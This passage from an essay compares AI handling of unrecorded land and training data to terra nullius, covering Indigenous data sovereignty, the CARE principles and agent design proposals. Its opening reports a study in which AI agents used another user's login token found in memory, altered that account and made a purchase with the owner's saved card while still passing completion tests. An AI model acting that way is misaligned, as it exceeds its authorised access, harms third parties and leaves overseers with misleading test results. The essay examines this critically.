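The closest test of this behavior, *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), gave agents a memory that contained another user's login token. When the record did not say whose token it was, each of the seven agents used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other user's account in 4 to 15. The agents also rarely checked whose account they had entered. After logging in with another user's token, DeepSeek looked up the account's profile in 12 of 98 runs and Sonnet in 5 of 116.

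The standard checks for task completion missed some of this misuse. In 29 runs, an agent passed the official check while using another user's token. In one of these runs, DeepSeek ignored a label naming the owner, bought a pair of earbuds with the owner's saved card, and passed all nine tests. A test that checks only whether a client got his land would have the same weakness.

Agents could do worse with land than with a login token. A token obviously belongs to some user, and a single query would have shown which one, but no query will identify the lineage that maintains a well. Agents could do better with land if the companies that build them to find it tell them to look for occupants.

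Models also tend to fill in missing facts when pressed for an answer. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about matters such as unemployment insurance without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5 per cent of answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3 per cent of answers to Chinese prompts. Without that instruction, they often answered English prompts in general terms or compared several countries. A model that must say in one line who owns an unregistered pasture might similarly assume that only the state's land law applies, but Wang and Suresh did not test customary law.

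Tests of models on human rights are recent. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, found no benchmark for reasoning about human rights law and built a pilot, on which models' overall accuracy ranged from 34 to 58 per cent. *UDHRBench* (2026) put 1,124 questions to four models, covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including one that protects property people own together. Answers that violated a right usually appealed to efficiency, risk management or scientific neutrality, and seldom rejected the right openly. "The land is underused" would be such an argument. But noticing a rights holder whom nobody has mentioned is harder than answering a question about rights.

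An agent might also do better than the officials it replaced. Captain Pennefather's 1882 report on Meriam landholding had no effect on the law. An agent that searched archives, court files and anthropologists' field notes could find such a report for each parcel far faster than a clerk could. But it would need instructions to keep searching when the register had no record of an owner.

### Training data as ownerless land

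Writers who compare AI with terra nullius are usually concerned with a different problem, the collection of text, images and recordings to train models. In *'Digital colonialism'* (November 2025), Russ-Smith and Lazarus argue that AI companies take people's data from the internet as if it belonged to no one. They also criticise bundled consent, which requires people to press "accept all" before they can use their phones or bank accounts. Startup Daily's reprint of the article, *Data nullius* (2025), includes their proposed remedy, "continuity of consent". People or communities would keep data on their own devices, and companies would have to ask each time they wanted to use it.

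*Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Sill, 2026) focuses more on who governs data than on who owns it. American law recognises tribes as sovereign, but agencies, researchers and cloud companies have most of the practical control over data about them. Sill uses "datum nullius" for the rules that make Indigenous knowledge "administratively available" even though a people claims jurisdiction over it. The two works therefore differ in the same way as the two definitions of terra nullius.

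In *Preventing AI Extractivism*, Schulz and Loewen-Colón (2026) argue for combining Indigenous data justice with access and benefit-sharing, a system countries developed for genetic resources such as medicinal plants. Under access and benefit-sharing, users agree to terms in advance and share what they earn.

In the Mapping the Doctrine of Discovery talk *How Colonial Law Shaped Modern Data Extraction*, Jordan Loewen-Colón makes two claims. The first is that colonial ideas about ownerless things passed through American property law into the rules that now govern data. The second is that taking land and extracting data have the same form, because each treats an existing relationship as legally empty. The second claim is easier to support, because the first needs evidence that the people who made data law drew on colonial law, much as Henry Reynolds needed evidence of what officials were reading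 in 1788. Loewen-Colón describes this research as still in development.

Rakesh Kumar, writing about Australia, warns that the phrase "digital terra nullius" can be "either too metaphorical or too determinist", and thinks it is useful only when a writer ties it to a particular place and time. Loose use of "terra nullius" had already caused confusion about what *Mabo* decided.

### Copying a song and fencing a river

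Much of the harm of colonisation came from people losing the land they lived on, as when a settler fenced a riverbank and the clan that fished there could no longer use it. Copying a novel is very different in this respect, because the novelist still has the novel after a company copies it.

Copying can still harm the holder. A community may need to keep a place secret, and it loses that secrecy as soon as someone copies the record. Manila Bulletin's *data sovereignty is youth sovereignty* (2025) gives the example of ecological records that expose sacred sites and hunting grounds to trespassers. A novelist can also lose sales if readers turn to a model that imitates her. These losses depend on what the data is and who uses it, while a clan that loses its only riverbank suffers whatever the settler does there.

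Another difference is that much of the text on the internet has a legally recognised owner. AI companies such as OpenAI and Google rely on fair use, an American rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. A company can plead fair use while accepting that a work has an owner, because the argument is that the owner's rights do not extend to this use. This argument is closer to Vattel's claim on surplus land than to the claim that land had no owner. Russ-Smith and Lazarus mention that Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors over pirated books for 1.5 billion US dollars, a remedy that no Aboriginal clan had for its land in 1847.

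Loewen-Colón replies that this protection is very uneven. Platforms that built their businesses on their users' posts now block AI companies from copying those posts and call the data their own, while the users have little say over either use. He has a good point about bargaining power, but enforcing ownership unequally is a different wrong from denying that anyone is an owner.

Some lawyers argue that certain data has no owner. According to Loewen-Colón, the South African lawyer Donrich Thaldar holds that a newly made file of a person's genetic data is *res nullius*. In Thaldar's view, a personal connection with a thing does not make anyone its owner, so the person the data describes does not automatically own the file. The file is therefore like Justinian's new island, which had no earlier holder. But Thaldar accepts that privacy and contract law also apply to the data, so the file's owner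 is not necessarily free to use it as they like.

### Knowledge that a group holds

The comparison with terra nullius works best for Indigenous knowledge that people hold under collective rules. Researchers, governments and churches collected much of this material without consent. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) describes how publishers later printed it and libraries digitised it, which left it open to scraping. Copyright in a recording usually belongs first to the person who made it, not to the people whose song it is. A system that checked copyright before copying might find the collector's name or an expired copyright, but it would not find the singers' community.

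Ruckstuhl, a scholar from the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu, explains that *taonga*, or treasured possessions, include language and knowledge as well as weapons and ornaments. Under the community's own rules, taonga belong to a descent group, and individuals hold them in trust for later generations. An elder who sang for a visiting researcher in 1920 may therefore have had no authority to give the song away.

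In 1991 Māori claimants took this issue to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi. The Tribunal found in 2011 that the government had failed to protect the relationship between Māori and their *taonga*. It treated guardianship and property as different ways of deciding who has rights and obligations. It found that Māori had no property rights in treasured plant and animal species, but that their relationship with those species deserved reasonable protection. Justice Blackburn had drawn a similar distinction between duties and property, but his ruling left the Yolngu with nothing. A system that searched for the owner of a treasured species could correctly report that it had none and still overlook people with a recognised interest in it.

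In the United States, a tribe's authority over data is less clear. Bailey Ulbricht, in an abstract reproduced in Turtle Talk's *Bailey Ulbricht on Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2025), notes that federal courts have no established body of decisions on the question. Here too, a missing record may lead a company's lawyer to conclude that the tribe has no claim.

### Recording land as unknown

The simplest safeguard is to classify every parcel in the database as held, free or unknown, and to start any parcel with no entry as unknown. The system could not offer an unknown parcel to anyone until somebody had found out more about it.

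Finding out which parcels are free takes work. In the invented district, officials who visited all 7,000 unregistered parcels would make five visits for each free parcel they found. If they used the imagery first and visited only the 3,640 parcels with no visible use, they would make 2.6 visits for each. The imagery is too unreliable to show that land is free, but it would still save 3,360 visits because in this example it is always right when it detects use. One team visiting ten parcels a week would still need seven years to finish, and landless families who could have farmed the free parcels would also be waiting.

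*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) sets out a more general rule for agents, the look-or-ask standard. It deals with requests such as "cancel my reservation" when the user may have two reservations. An agent may act only if every assumption behind the action meets one of these conditions:

- The agent has seen evidence that settles it.
- The agent has asked the user, and the user has decided the point or authorised the action anyway.
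- The agent tells the user about it while the action can still be undone.

When an agent finds no register entry for a parcel, the land may still have a holder, since the register does not list every holder. Asking the user does not help much, because the user is the company that wants the land and may be happy to confirm that nobody owns it. The standard protects users from an agent's guesses. To protect herders as well, its designers would have to require the agent to ask people who might hold the land whether they do, and to tell them what it has done early enough for them to object.

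Another proposal, *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), describes files in which a website's owner tells agents what they may do there, for example that they must not click the "Post" button. This suits people who run websites, but a lineage that owns a seasonal well has nowhere to publish such a file. An agent that took the missing file as permission would repeat the colonial mistake of treating inhabited land as unowned.

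### Looking for claimants

To find out whether unrecorded land has an owner, someone has to go and ask, preferably in the season when the herders are there. Consulting people properly is slow, even for a project that takes nobody's land. In *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) built software that finds Indigenous knowledge in research papers about the Canadian Arctic, using categories they developed with Inuit partners. They began with a four-day workshop in January 2024 and revised the categories with the community until December 2025. By then, their research group had worked with the local heritage society for more than ten years. Human review was still limited. One of their methods picked out more than 6,500 matching passages, and experts checked 105.

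An invitation to come forward will also attract people with no real claim, as Brazil's self-declared registry did. Officials could limit the damage by letting a claim pause a lease without giving the claimant any title, so a land grabber would gain no document to show a buyer. He could still delay a clinic and ask for money to withdraw the claim, so officials would need a deadline for investigating claims and a penalty for deliberate lies. They could instead demand strong proof before pausing a lease, but the people with the fewest documents would find that hardest to provide, as the Yorta Yorta did in court.

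### Consent and the CARE principles

Free, prior and informed consent means a community can agree or refuse without pressure, before a project starts, and with enough information to judge it. The United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights includes the principle, although Ruckstuhl notes that the declaration has only moral force. Spotted Elk reports that speakers at a 2026 event on AI and Indigenous rights proposed the principle as a basis for tribes to assert control over their data.

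Westlake's objection that outsiders rarely know who has authority to agree still applies. A company may get a chief's signature while the people who use the forest know nothing about it, and two families may disagree about who has authority over a song. But a company that doesn't know who can consent has reason to find out or stay away, and no reason to proceed without asking.

Consent is hardest to obtain at the scale of a training dataset. The United Nations (2026) counts more than 476 million Indigenous people in thousands of communities, and a company that copied billions of web pages could not ask all of them about every page. More realistically, it could leave out collections that it knows contain Indigenous material until it has asked the communities concerned. This would also disadvantage those communities, since models would then work less well in their languages, and some would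 prefer to be included on terms they had agreed to.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance issued the CARE principles in 2019. The principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, and they apply throughout the life of the data. They build on older rules such as OCAP, under which Canada's First Nations claim rights of ownership, control, access and possession over their data. Azin and colleagues give the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station that refused companies' offers to buy its language recordings and wrote a guardianship licence to govern their use.

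This kind of licence works only while it stays attached to the recording. If someone copies the file without it, a system that later finds the copy cannot detect that Te Hiku Media controls it. The principles also have no legal force of their own. Sill suggests that agencies and courts treat them as evidence of Indigenous norms when interpreting contracts and laws. This could give a community a remedy even if a company never adopted the principles.

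Waiting for governments to make binding rules has its own drawbacks. Ruckstuhl finds no government activity on the issues between the Waitangi Tribunal's 2011 report and 2019. An article summarised in Turtle Talk's *Leeds, Phillips, and Bledsoe Downes on Implementing Tribal Data Sovereignty* argues that such delays let outsiders build advantages that are difficult to undo, and advises tribes to pass their own codes and write protections into their contracts now.

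### Steps that can be undone

No search will find every claimant, so it matters whether a mistake can be reversed. A company could reserve a parcel for two years and let any herders who turn up keep grazing there, but it could not restore an old forest after clearing it. Legal acts can be just as final. In Australia, a freehold grant usually extinguishes native title permanently.

The best time to correct a mistake with data is before training, when a company can easily leave out a recording. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which forbids unauthorised copying of its material, once demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data. Deleting the data prevents future downloads, but it does not change a model already trained on it.

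Temporary arrangements make investment harder. A company will hesitate to plant trees that take thirty years to grow on land it may have to give back in two, and its bank will be even more reluctant to finance them. The terms also decide who loses if nobody checks whether the land is free. If a lease lapses without an official's confirmation, the company has a reason to get the survey done. But the herders can lose their pasture without ever hearing about the deadline if the lease becomes permanent unless somebody objects.
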